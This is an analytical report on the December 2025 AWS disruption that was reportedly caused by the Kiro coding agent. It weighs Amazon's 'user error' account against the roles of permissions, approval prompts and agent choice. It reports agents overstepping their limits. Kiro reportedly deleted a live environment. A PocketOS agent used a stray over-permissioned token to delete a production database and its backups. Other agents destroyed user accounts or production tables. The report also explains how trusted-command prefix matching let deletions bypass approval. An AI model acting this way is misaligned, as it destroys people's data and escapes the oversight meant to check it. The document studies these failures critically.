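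*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), published two months before the disruption, calls an agent's use of a user's permissions "impersonation" and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent would present a token naming both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that a system should check every action, when it is requested, against both the agent's identity and its delegated authority. An administrator could then withdraw one agent's access without locking out the engineer.

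Other proposals limit the agent's authority. *Access Control for Agentic AI* includes a rule that delegation can reduce authority but never increase it, as with AWS session policies. CapScope, a system described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), uses trusted input to set a limit on the agent's authority for the whole task and checks each tool call against it. The permissions are stored outside the text that the model processes, so the agent cannot gain more through its own reasoning. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys a stricter approach, in which the agent never holds the credentials. An intermediary keeps them, checks that the agent's permissions allow a requested operation, and carries it out.

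Much of this was still research in December 2025, but the simplest protection, restricting deletion to a named stack, was already available. Classmethod had shown how to do it almost two years earlier, and it works whether or not the system can recognise an agent. A separate identity does not protect anything by itself. If Kiro had worked under its own identity with all of the engineer's permissions, AWS would still have allowed it to delete the environment, although its commands would have been much easier to tell from the engineer's in the logs.

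## Whether Kiro asks before it acts

Amazon told several outlets that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's documentation does not support so broad a claim. In the default mode of the development environment, Kiro changes files without asking. It does normally ask before running a shell command, a typed instruction that is a common way to delete something on AWS. If Kiro deleted the AWS environment by command, it should have shown the engineer an approval prompt, unless someone had switched the prompt off.

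### The defaults in December 2025

Kiro's development environment has two modes. In Autopilot, the default, Kiro applies its file changes immediately, and the developer can inspect them afterwards, undo them or interrupt the work. In Supervised mode, Kiro stops so the developer can accept or reject its edits.

AWS revises these pages often, and most public versions date from well after the disruption, but two copies date from within days of it. *Kiro Chat Complete Documentation*, a third party's copy, is dated 11 December 2025, and AWS's own copy is dated 18 December. In the earlier copy, Kiro in Supervised mode waits for approval of each proposed action, whereas in the later one it pauses only after a turn that contains file edits. That matches a change AWS announced with version 0.8, in Kiro's *Web Tools, Subagents, Contextual Hooks, and Per-File Code Review*. Both copies describe Autopilot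 the same way, so it was very probably the default when Cost Explorer failed.

AWS's pages were inconsistent about whether Kiro needed approval to run commands. According to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the agent could edit code, "run commands" and make architectural decisions "without asking for approval at each step". According to Kiro's *Terminal integration*, which has the same date, Kiro asked for approval "before running any command". Both sentences also appear in the copy from 11 December.

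They are compatible if Autopilot ran only commands the user had already chosen to trust, and AWS's later explanations favour this reading. Its August 2026 security guidance describes a "separate approval path" for shell commands that applies in both modes. By November 2026 AWS had renamed Autopilot "Accept file changes". Kiro's *Permissions* explains that the renamed mode works the same way as Autopilot did and asks before it runs commands. Still, a developer who had read only the Autopilot page in December could reasonably have expected Kiro to run every command without asking.

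The command-line version was stricter. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, updated on 8 January 2026, lists reading files as the only action that needed no confirmation by default. Kiro had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used its built-in tool for calling AWS. Amazon's claim is therefore nearly right for the command-line version but wrong about file changes in the development environment.

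All of this describes the product AWS sold to customers. How Amazon had configured Kiro for its own engineers is unknown. The company may have given them a ready-made list of trusted commands, or stricter settings than customers get, and individual engineers may have changed those settings.

### How a user can switch the prompts off

When Kiro proposes a command in the development environment, the developer can modify it, reject it, run it once, or choose "Run and Trust", which runs it and lets similar commands run later without a prompt. Developers can also write the list of trusted commands by hand, for one project or for all projects.

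In December, Kiro checked this list by prefix matching, which means that it compared the start of a command with each entry. An entry without an asterisk matched only that exact command. An entry ending in an asterisk matched any command that began with the text before it, and an asterisk alone matched everything. Applied to the invented production stack `report-live`, the rules give these results:

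| Entry on the trusted list | `aws cloudformation describe-stacks` | `aws cloudformation delete-stack --stack-name report-live` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kiro asks | Kiro asks |
| `aws cloudformation describe-stacks` | Runs | Kiro asks |
| `aws cloudformation *` | Runs | Runs |
| `*` | Runs | Runs |

Even a fairly narrow entry could let a deletion through. The `&&` operator joins two commands so that the second runs if the first succeeds, and Kiro checked only the beginning of the whole line. The entry `aws cloudformation describe-stacks *`, which appears to allow only harmless lookups, would therefore also have allowed a line that looked up a stack and then deleted it. AWS has since changed Kiro to split such lines and check each part.

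AWS's copy from 18 December also describes a denylist. If a command contains any text on the denylist, Kiro asks for approval even if the user trusts every command. AWS suggested nine entries, among them `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. None of the nine would have matched the `delete-stack` command above. They mostly protect the developer's own computer, and a user who wanted a prompt before every cloud deletion had to add their own entries.

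In the command-line version, a user can switch off every prompt by typing `/tools trust-all`. In Kiro's documentation, AWS advises using this only in development or testing, "never in production", and with AWS credentials that have minimal permissions. For work with production resources, AWS also recommends making Kiro ask before each use of the AWS tool.

### Permission and approval

Approval settings determine which of its permitted actions an agent must ask about first. AWS's servers check permissions against the role, whose credentials Kiro normally shares with the engineer. Kiro handles approval on the engineer's machine, and the permission check does not depend on whether anyone clicked "Run". AWS makes the same distinction in its security guidance, which describes Autopilot and Supervised mode as differing in "the review workflow, not the underlying permissions".

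An agent with a broad role can delete production, but if it has to ask first, the engineer can still refuse. An agent with a narrow role can try the same deletion without asking, but AWS will reject it. A bad deletion succeeds only if each protection is missing or fails.

The misconfigured role explains why AWS accepted the deletion, if there was one, but not why Kiro went ahead, because a role's policy has no effect on Kiro's trusted list. In its email to Computerworld, Amazon called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The role is good evidence that access control was an issue, but hardly any evidence that autonomy was not. Kiro's autonomy depended on what it could do without asking, and Amazon has described only the default for that.

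The default also creates a difficulty for Amazon. Either Kiro asked before the deletion and an engineer said yes, or the default did not apply and the assurance that Kiro asks by default is irrelevant to what happened.

### What Kiro asked and what the engineer answered

In *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (Computerworld), Evan Schuman reports that AWS would not tell him what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied. He compares the engineer to someone who is in theory in charge of a self-driving car but has no time to react when it leaves the road without warning. The comparison works well only if Kiro deleted the environment without asking first. If Kiro stopped and waited for an answer, the engineer could have taken as long as they liked.

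Someone may have trusted the command in advance, with a wildcard, with "Run and Trust" or by trusting all tools. Kiro would then have chosen the deletion and carried it out before anyone else had judged whether it was sensible, so the agent's choice would matter a great deal. There would still be a user error, but it would be in Kiro's settings rather than in the role, where Amazon places it. If Amazon had supplied the trusted list, the mistake would also be the company's.

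Schuman guessed that the engineer had approved a vague request to clean up the environment. Kiro's documented prompts show the command itself, so the engineer would probably have approved such a request earlier, while Kiro was discussing its plan. But commands can be vague too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of damage that agents have done to people's files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside the script. A team's deployment script could hide a deletion in the same way. The engineer would then have approved something without knowing that it would delete production, and much of the fault would shift to the agent, for its choice and for how it presented that choice.

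"User error" fits best if the engineer approved a clear request. Kiro would still have recommended a bad fix, but a person who could have refused it would have approved it. Schuman accepts that saying yes to an explicit proposal to delete and recreate the environment would have been user error, but thinks it "highly unlikely" that this happened. Even if it did, the engineer might have had an excuse, because they were mistaken about their privileges and may have thought the command could affect only a test copy.

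Amazon's public answers are modest evidence that no engineer clearly approved the deletion. A record of an engineer agreeing to an explicit deletion would be the best support for the company's account, but Amazon instead cited what Kiro does by default. A wish to spare the engineer cannot fully explain this, because Amazon was already blaming the user in public.

Finally, the change may have been made without any approval prompt. In Autopilot, Kiro could have rewritten the environment's configuration files without asking. If an automated pipeline then deployed them, AWS could have replaced the environment without Kiro running a delete command. Version 0.8 of Kiro, which AWS seems to have released at about this time, also let users set up shell commands that run automatically at certain points in the agent's work. Nobody has reported either of these happening. If one did, the main faults would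 be Kiro's edit and a pipeline that deployed it unchecked, and the engineer might have had nothing to approve.

Of these possibilities, a vague request best fits both the senior employee's phrase "without intervention" and the "approved system request" in Schuman's article, but this explanation is still only Schuman's guess.

### How closely people read approval prompts

If Kiro did ask, the prompt may have been a weak safeguard, because people who see too many prompts can stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Researchers measured it in several ways in 2026, though none of them studied Kiro or Amazon's engineers.

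Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it was using these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. An engineer repairing a live system would probably be more careful, but these caveats do less to explain why refusals declined over a session.

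People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3 percent of the time, and 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them, which may be why most participants noticed that the deletion was out of place. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

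Surveys of developers give a similar picture, though they rely on people describing their own habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43 percent among those who did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

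For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This partly supports Amazon's view of the engineer's responsibility, because an engineer should have noticed a prompt that plainly mentioned deletion. It doesn't support that view for a prompt that left deletion out or mentioned it unclearly. One interviewee also described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different.

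Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some shell commands run automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved users who approved prompts that did not make the effect of a command clear. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

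### The missing second approver

Amazon normally also required a second person's approval, which the Financial Times's sources said was absent here. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro "normally requires sign-off from two humans to push changes". This was probably Amazon's own rule for production, since Kiro's documentation describes no such feature and a single developer can approve a command. A commentary in the AI Incident Database also interprets it this way, arguing that a human engineer would typically have needed a colleague's approval but that Kiro's actions "didn't trigger this requirement".

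The broad, misconfigured role may explain both why AWS accepted the change and why no second person saw it. If the role let the engineer change production directly, Kiro could have done the same without a colleague's sign-off. That would support Amazon's defence, although it would still not explain what happened to Kiro's own prompt.

Alternatively, Amazon's rules may not have required a second approval for this kind of access, whatever the role allowed. Amazon later listed mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards, which suggests it had not been mandatory everywhere before. If so, the gap was in the company's rules, and it would be unfair to call it the engineer's error.

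The engineer was badly placed to catch the mistake alone. They wanted the fault fixed, may already have approved a string of harmless commands, and were wrong about what their role could do. A colleague might not have shared that belief. Reviewers miss things too, and 55 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files. But a proposal to delete a live environment can fit on one line, and a colleague who saw it stated plainly would probably have asked why.

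## Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence

Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", since an engineer working by hand or with some other developer tool could have run into the same problem. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The engineer was using a role whose permissions were too broad.
2. Any person or program using that role could have done the same damage.
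3. It was therefore incidental that an AI agent was using it.

Both premises are probably true, but the conclusion does not follow. The premises show only that the disruption could have happened without Kiro. The conclusion requires that it was about as likely to happen without Kiro. A sober driver can skid off an icy bend, but that does not make it a coincidence that a driver who skidded was drunk.

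### Two ways to test for a cause

Under the but-for test, which lawyers often use, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The broad role was a but-for cause, because AWS would have refused the harmful action under a narrower one. That does not rule out Kiro, since an event can have several but-for causes. Whether Kiro was one depends on what the engineer would have done without it. Kiro was a but-for cause if the engineer would have found the fault and changed one setting, leaving Cost Explorer up, but not if the engineer would have rebuilt the same environment by hand and caused the same disruption. Amazon has not said what the fault was or how its engineers usually repaired it.

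Nobody can rerun the day without Kiro, so it may be more useful to ask whether giving such jobs to an agent makes a disruption more likely. That question can be answered with data on many similar jobs.

Amazon could have made a better argument that the AI's involvement was a coincidence. It was urging its engineers to use AI tools, and if most of them have one open, most incidents will involve one even if the tools are harmless. Two incidents in a few months are therefore weak evidence that AI tools cause trouble. But this argument works best when the tool was open and played no part in the incident, and the newspaper's sources say that Kiro made the change.

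### Three chances multiplied together

A disruption of this kind requires a role that is too broad, a destructive command, and the failure or absence of every check that might have stopped the command. The risk is the product of three chances:

risk = P(role too broad) × P(destructive command, given a broad role) × P(nothing stops it, given the command)

Amazon's explanation is about the first factor. Even if an agent doesn't change that factor, it can change the second by choosing different remedies than an engineer would, or the third if people check its work less closely. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

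| | Engineer alone | Engineer with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role is too broad | 10% | 10% |
| Destructive command follows | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Nothing stops it | 20% | 50% |
| Disruptions per million jobs | 20 | 100 |

In this example, the same disruption can happen with or without an agent, as Amazon says, but it happens five times as often with one. If the company corrected its roles until only 1 percent were too broad, disruptions per million jobs would fall to 2 with the engineer and 10 with the agent. That would prevent nine disruptions in ten, but the agent would still cause five times as many as the engineer. With other invented numbers, the agent would be safer. If it issued destructive commands half as often as the engineer and faced the same checks, it would cause 10 disruptions per million jobs before the roles were corrected, compared with the engineer's 20.

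An incident at PocketOS in April 2026 illustrates the second factor. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a coding agent's credentials failed while it was working on a test system. It found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider later recovered the data from its own backups. Anyone who found the token could have done this, so both of Amazon's premises would hold here too. But few engineers with a login problem on a test system would search unrelated files for another credential and use it to delete something. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how both premises can be true when the agent's involvement is hardly a coincidence.

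The third factor partly favours Amazon. The engineers in December did not need a second person's approval, and if the same was true of work done by hand, an engineer's own mistake would have gone through as well. But developers may check an agent's work less than they should. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which 96 percent did not trust AI code to be functionally correct but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a tool for checking code, and the survey did not establish how often developers check code they wrote themselves.

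### How much of the risk an agent accounts for

Epidemiologists use a formula to calculate the share of illness among smokers that is due to smoking, and it applies equally well to AI agents. This share, called the attributable fraction, is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, or the risk with an agent divided by the risk without one.

| RR | 1 − 1/RR | Of 100 disruptions with an agent |
|---|---|---|
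| 1 | 0 | All 100 would have happened anyway |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 would have happened anyway |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 would have happened anyway |

In the invented example, RR is 5, so the agent accounts for 80 of its 100 disruptions. "Coincidence" is a fair description only if RR is close to 1. At an RR of 2, there is already an even chance that a given disruption would not have happened without the agent.

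Applying the formula to a single event assumes that the December job was typical and that agents only add disruptions, never preventing ones that engineers would have caused. The second assumption is probably false, because agents and people make different mistakes. Suppose that engineers working alone would cause 20 disruptions in a million jobs, and that agents given the same jobs would cause 20 others. RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, yet an engineer would have avoided all of the agents' disruptions. Proof that agents are no more dangerous on average would therefore not establish that Kiro's involvement in this job was a coincidence.

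The size of RR also depends on whether risk is counted per command, per job or per hour. If each command has a chance *p* of causing a disruption, the chance of at least one disruption in *n* commands is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 for both people and agents, which is again an invented figure. An engineer who types 20 commands in an hour has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a disruption in that hour. An agent that runs 200 commands in an hour has a chance of about 2 percent, even though its risk per command is the same.

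The agent may finish the same job in a tenth of the time, in which case the risk per job is the same. The company's total risk rises if agents use more commands for each job or if the company takes on more jobs. There is good evidence that companies make more changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51 percent in a year, and that AI agents accounted for over 80 percent of that growth. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly total more than doubled as its developers took up AI, and that the increase prompted the company to review its reliability controls.

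However, most of an agent's commands may be harmless. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Kiro's command-line version and investigates alarms for the Kiro team. About 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read information. At that rate, about six of the 200 commands in the example could change anything. An agent repairing a system, as Kiro reportedly was, has to make more changes than one that only diagnoses faults.

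### Quinn's CloudFormation reconstruction

The best support for Amazon's argument comes from Corey Quinn, a critic of the company, who wrote a column about the disruption for The Register, a technology news site, in February 2026. LowEndBox's *The New Reality* quotes the column at length. In Quinn's reconstruction, someone using Kiro was in a production environment by mistake when the agent "fired off a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace". Quinn says he pieced this together from Reddit posts, comments on the incident and Amazon's statement. Amazon has not confirmed it.

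CloudFormation is ordinary infrastructure software with no AI in it. To change an environment, an engineer edits its configuration file, called a template, and submits it again. CloudFormation compares the two versions to determine what to do with each resource. It can change some properties in place, but others, such as the name of a DynamoDB table, are fixed when the resource is created. If the engineer edits the name, CloudFormation creates a new, empty table, connects the rest of the stack to it and then deletes the old one. The old data is lost unless there is a backup or the template contains an instruction to keep the original table.

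A one-line edit can therefore destroy a production database, whoever makes it. CloudFormation can preview which resources it would replace, but an engineer in a hurry may skip or misread the preview. An engineer can also delete a whole stack and recreate it from the template, and mistaking production for the test copy is then enough to cause an outage. If this is what happened in December, an engineer working by hand might have done much the same thing, and RR could be close to 1.

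Quinn's phrase could describe either mechanism. If Kiro made a small edit that caused CloudFormation to replace something, it may never have chosen deletion. Deleting the stack and rebuilding it, however, would have been Kiro's own choice, and a drastic one that an engineer might have rejected. The newspaper's phrase "delete and recreate the environment" fits the second mechanism better. The 13 hours fit either, since restoring lost data can take as long as rebuilding servers.

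Agents have made the first kind of mistake elsewhere. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who wanted help with passwordless login. The agent edited the configuration for Terraform, a tool similar to CloudFormation, in a way that recreated the application's store of user accounts. The developer said this destroyed existing users' data. An engineer could easily have made the same edit. But after the developer complained, the agent made another change that would have deleted the accounts again. A person who had just destroyed a customer database would probably have been more careful with the next edit.

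The reconstruction fits Amazon's account of an engineer who misunderstood their privileges, because someone who believes they are in a test environment will also believe their role cannot harm production. It is plausible, and Quinn does not think AI coding tools are "uniquely dangerous". It shows how the AI's involvement could have been a coincidence, but it is little evidence that it was, because it comes from public comments by people who may have had no inside knowledge.

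### Whether a person would have noticed the mistake

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, objects to Amazon's comparison with manual work, arguing that someone typing out a series of commands has time to notice a mistake and that an agent lacks context about the consequences of what it does.

Agents can act too fast for anyone to intervene. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report from spring 2026 that an agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds. But engineers have long used scripts and other automation that are just as fast. Soper and Gillum (2021), in *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage*, reported, citing Amazon's statement, that an automated program caused the December 2021 AWS outage, which affected Netflix and Disney's theme parks. The October 2025 outage also began in automated software. Amazon did not attribute either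 outage to an AI agent.

People also make such mistakes when they type commands themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites several, among them an engineer's account of deleting the wrong storage bucket. The best known happened in January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. An engineer wiped the database directory on the main production server, thinking it was the secondary one, and stopped the command a second or two later, after about 300 gigabytes had been deleted. The engineer had time to notice the mistake while typing the command, but noticed it only after pressing Enter.

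So speed distinguishes agents from people but not from other developer tools, and Amazon's statement covered both. A more important difference is that a script carries out steps its author chose in advance, while an agent composes its commands during the job. Colleagues can read a script and try it on a test copy before anyone runs it in production. An agent may choose different commands if it gets the same request again, so a successful trial is weaker evidence that the next run will be safe.

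Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* goes further than O'Reilly's second point and argues that agents cannot reason about cause and effect, citing the Amazon incident as an "object lesson". This is too sweeping. The agent Somarouthu described took less than 14 minutes to trace a production failure to two possible causes and rule out the other explanations, which it could hardly have done without reasoning about causes.

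The narrower objection is stronger. An engineer on the team usually knows that customers depend on a particular environment or that the last rebuild took a whole day, but an agent may not unless someone tells it. In Quinn's reconstruction, however, the engineer did not realise that the environment was production, and so also lacked the most important context. Working by hand might still have helped, because typing or selecting the name of a production stack gives an engineer another chance to notice which environment they are in.

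### Whether mistakes are more common with AI tools

To test Amazon's claim that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, analysts would need a record of every change to production, including commands as well as code. For each change, it would have to show whether an agent or a person made it, how risky the task was, who reviewed it, and how serious any resulting incident was. Analysts could then compare the number of incidents per change for agents and people on similar tasks.

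Large technology companies can collect much of this data. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company that receives tens of thousands of changes a day from its engineers and can trace some outages to a particular change. Amazon has published no such comparison.

Less than three weeks after Amazon's reply, the Financial Times reported on an internal briefing note from the company's retail business. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the story. Fortune (2026), citing the newspaper, added that someone had quickly deleted the reference to AI. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools, and that none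 had involved AI-written code. In the one case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The note suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected a connection, but it does not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of AI-assisted changes that went well.

Researchers elsewhere have made better comparisons, mostly by counting reverts, which are changes that engineers undo after accepting them. The largest study, Google's *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026, using records of which text AI had generated. In the programming language C++, AI-generated changes failed to build into a working program about 1.3 times as often as human ones. Reviewers also left nearly twice as many comments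 on them that the developer had to resolve. But engineers reverted AI-generated changes slightly less often, at about 0.9 times the rate for human ones.

Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers catch most of the serious errors. AI makes more errors at Google, but fewer of them get past these checks. The revert rate is less reassuring about the December incident because Kiro's change did not need a second person's approval. The build failure rate may be a better guide to what an agent does before anyone checks its work, although a failed build is much less serious than a deletion.

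In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company before and after they took up AI tools, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The proportion of reverts did not rise. At the level of AI use the company had reached by the end, each developer had 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests, which works out at about 22 percent fewer reverts per change. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, so some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. The researchers warn that reverts do not capture defects and incidents that engineers handle in other ways.

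Results from open-source projects vary with the agent and the measure. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted changes by Anthropic's Claude Code 32 percent less often than human changes, but reverted changes by another agent, OpenHands, 34 percent more often. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for changes that could break other software that relies on the code. It found them in 3.45 percent of 23,333 patches by agents and 7.4 percent of 36,991 patches by people.

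Other evidence points against Amazon. Google's annual DORA report on software development, based on a survey in June and July 2025, found that organisations using more AI had less stable software delivery (Google, 2025), which is measured partly by the share of deployments that fail (RedMonk, 2025). The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability, and Google Cloud (2025) attributes it to more changes passing through weak testing and control systems. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled in its 2026 data on 22,000 developers. Incidents are closer to the subject of Amazon's claim than reverts are. But Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its figure compares two periods, not AI-assisted changes with human ones. Pull requests had also become 51 percent larger, which alone would make each more likely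 to cause problems.

All these comparisons are subject to selection effects, as Meta's figures show. Changes that its automated review system handled had one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes, largely because the system selects low-risk ones. Developers may likewise give agents easier tasks, which would make the agents seem safer than they are. Results also go out of date quickly. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, October 2026) reported that the success rate of automated checks on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low. The older, worse figures are probably more relevant to judging what Kiro was likely to do in December 2025.

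Amazon's claim was therefore defensible for code changes, where the better-designed studies found risk ratios fairly close to 1, some above and some below. But Kiro was reportedly acting on a live system, and none of these studies measures how often people or agents delete one by mistake. Even for ordinary programming, data on people's uncorrected first attempts is scarce. *Between the Commits* (2026) found faults in the program's own logic in 3.8 percent of an AI's attempts at writing code, but could find no comparable figure for human programmers. The AI fixed all of these faults before saving its work.

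## Whether a permission error can be separated from an agent's error

Even if AI tools make no more mistakes than people on average, Kiro may have made one in December. Amazon blames a mistake in the engineer's permissions, but this defence works only if that mistake rules out one by the agent.

### Three kinds of error

A permission error occurs when an identity can do something it should not be able to. A choice error occurs when a person or agent picks a bad action from those available. An oversight error occurs when a check that should have stopped a bad action is missing, or when someone skips it or approves the action without examining it.

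An action is open to an agent if the system would carry it out, whatever the agent's instructions are. If a team tells an agent to leave production alone but gives it credentials that can delete production, the team has already made a permission error, because deletion is open to the agent. If the agent then deletes production, it makes a choice error. The choice error happens at a particular moment, but a permission error can last for years without doing harm.

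A fair way to judge Kiro's choice is to ask whether a competent engineer with the same information, and the same chance to get more, would have done the same. This is fairer than judging by results, which would make any action that interrupts a live service for 13 hours a bad one. If someone told Kiro that the environment was a test copy, deleting it might have been a sound choice with a bad result, and the error would belong to whoever misinformed it. But if Kiro could have checked with one harmless command and did not, its choice was still bad.

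Permissions and choices can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. "Narrow" here means no wider than the task needs.

| | Sound choice | Unsound choice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The job gets done | The system refuses the action, or the damage stays within what the job needed access to |
| Broad permissions | The job gets done, and nobody notices the excess permissions | Anything the permissions cover can be lost, unless a check stops the action |

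Agents with broad permissions may often make sound choices, but those cases rarely make the news. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who ran coding agents with approval prompts off, on machines that held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. The developers had just created those tables as scratch copies and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data. Reviewers judged the deletions authorised and harmless, although the same permissions would have let the agents do serious damage on another task.

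Narrow permissions can't prevent all damage either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes an agent that recreated an application's store of user accounts. The agent was helping to change how those users logged in, so it had good reason to edit the store's configuration. The paper attributes the damage to the agent's failure to follow instructions, arguing that once the developer had complained about the lost data, the agent should have inferred that it must not touch the accounts again.

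### Where the December event belongs

All the accounts of the December incident involve broad permissions. They differ on who chose the deletion, whether that choice was reasonable, and which check failed.

| Account | Permissions | Choice | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Financial Times's sources | Broad, because Kiro had whatever the engineer had | Unsound, and made by Kiro | No second person had to approve |
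| Amazon | Broad, because of a misconfigured role | Not described | Kiro asks by default, but Amazon does not say whether it asked |
| Quinn's reconstruction | Broad enough to replace a production environment | Perhaps sound for a test copy, but the user was in production by mistake | Not described |
| Schuman's guess | Broad | Unsound, and proposed by Kiro | The engineer agreed to a vague request |

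Amazon's account is the only one that assigns blame without explaining the choice to delete the environment. "Not AI error" is true only if that choice was sound or a person made it, and Amazon has publicly claimed neither. Quinn's mocking paraphrase of the company's position adds the claim that a person made it: "the AI did exactly what it was told to do". If an engineer did tell Kiro to delete the environment, the mistaken choice was the engineer's, but the newspaper's sources describe something different.

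*AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, disputes that there was a permission error. It says Amazon deliberately gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, so nothing about Kiro's access was "misconfigured". This is half right, because such a policy would explain why Kiro had the engineer's permissions, but not why the engineer's role was broader than expected. Amazon's rules may have allowed Kiro to inherit the engineer's permissions, but not such a broad role for the engineer. There would then be two permission errors, one in the role and one in the policy, and "user error" describes at most the one in the role.

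### The critics' argument and Amazon's best reply

The most direct attack on Amazon's position came from an IT manager who writes the newsletter Tech Between the Lines. In Tech Between the Lines' *When Your AI Coding Tool Breaks Production* (2026), the manager argues that an ordinary tool with the same permissions would have waited for someone to type a command, whereas "Kiro decided what the command should be". Written out in steps, the argument is:

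1. A permission only makes harm possible.
2. For the harm to happen, someone or something must choose the harmful action.
3. In December, Kiro chose it.
4. Kiro's choice was therefore a cause of the disruption, along with the role.

Amazon's best reply, which it has never made in full, is that when a bad choice does damage, the control that failed is the limit on what the tool or engineer could do. Companies set such limits because nobody can rely on a tool, or on a tired engineer, to choose well every time. Amazon came close to this argument in March 2026, when it said of an incident on its shopping site that "our systems allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact". There, it treated the mistake and the failure to contain it as separate. In February, it had called the failure to contain the damage "user error" and mentioned no other mistake.

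Permissions make harm possible, as the scratch tables show, but they also influence the agent's choices. If an agent tries to delete an environment and is refused, it has to find another remedy or ask for help. An agent with narrower permissions may therefore make better choices, even if its judgement is no better.

CloudFormation can replace a database because someone edited its name, so a database can be deleted without anyone choosing to delete it. The claim that something must choose the harmful action is therefore too strong, but the argument still holds if it requires only that something choose an action that leads to the harm. However, an agent that makes a small edit with an unforeseen result has made a much more ordinary mistake than one that decides to delete a live environment.

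The claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment is the weakest step in the argument, because it rests on unnamed sources. Reports differ even on Kiro's task. According to the newsletter, engineers had told Kiro to fix a minor bug, while according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it came across an issue. If an engineer approved a clear proposal to delete the environment, the choice was partly the engineer's.

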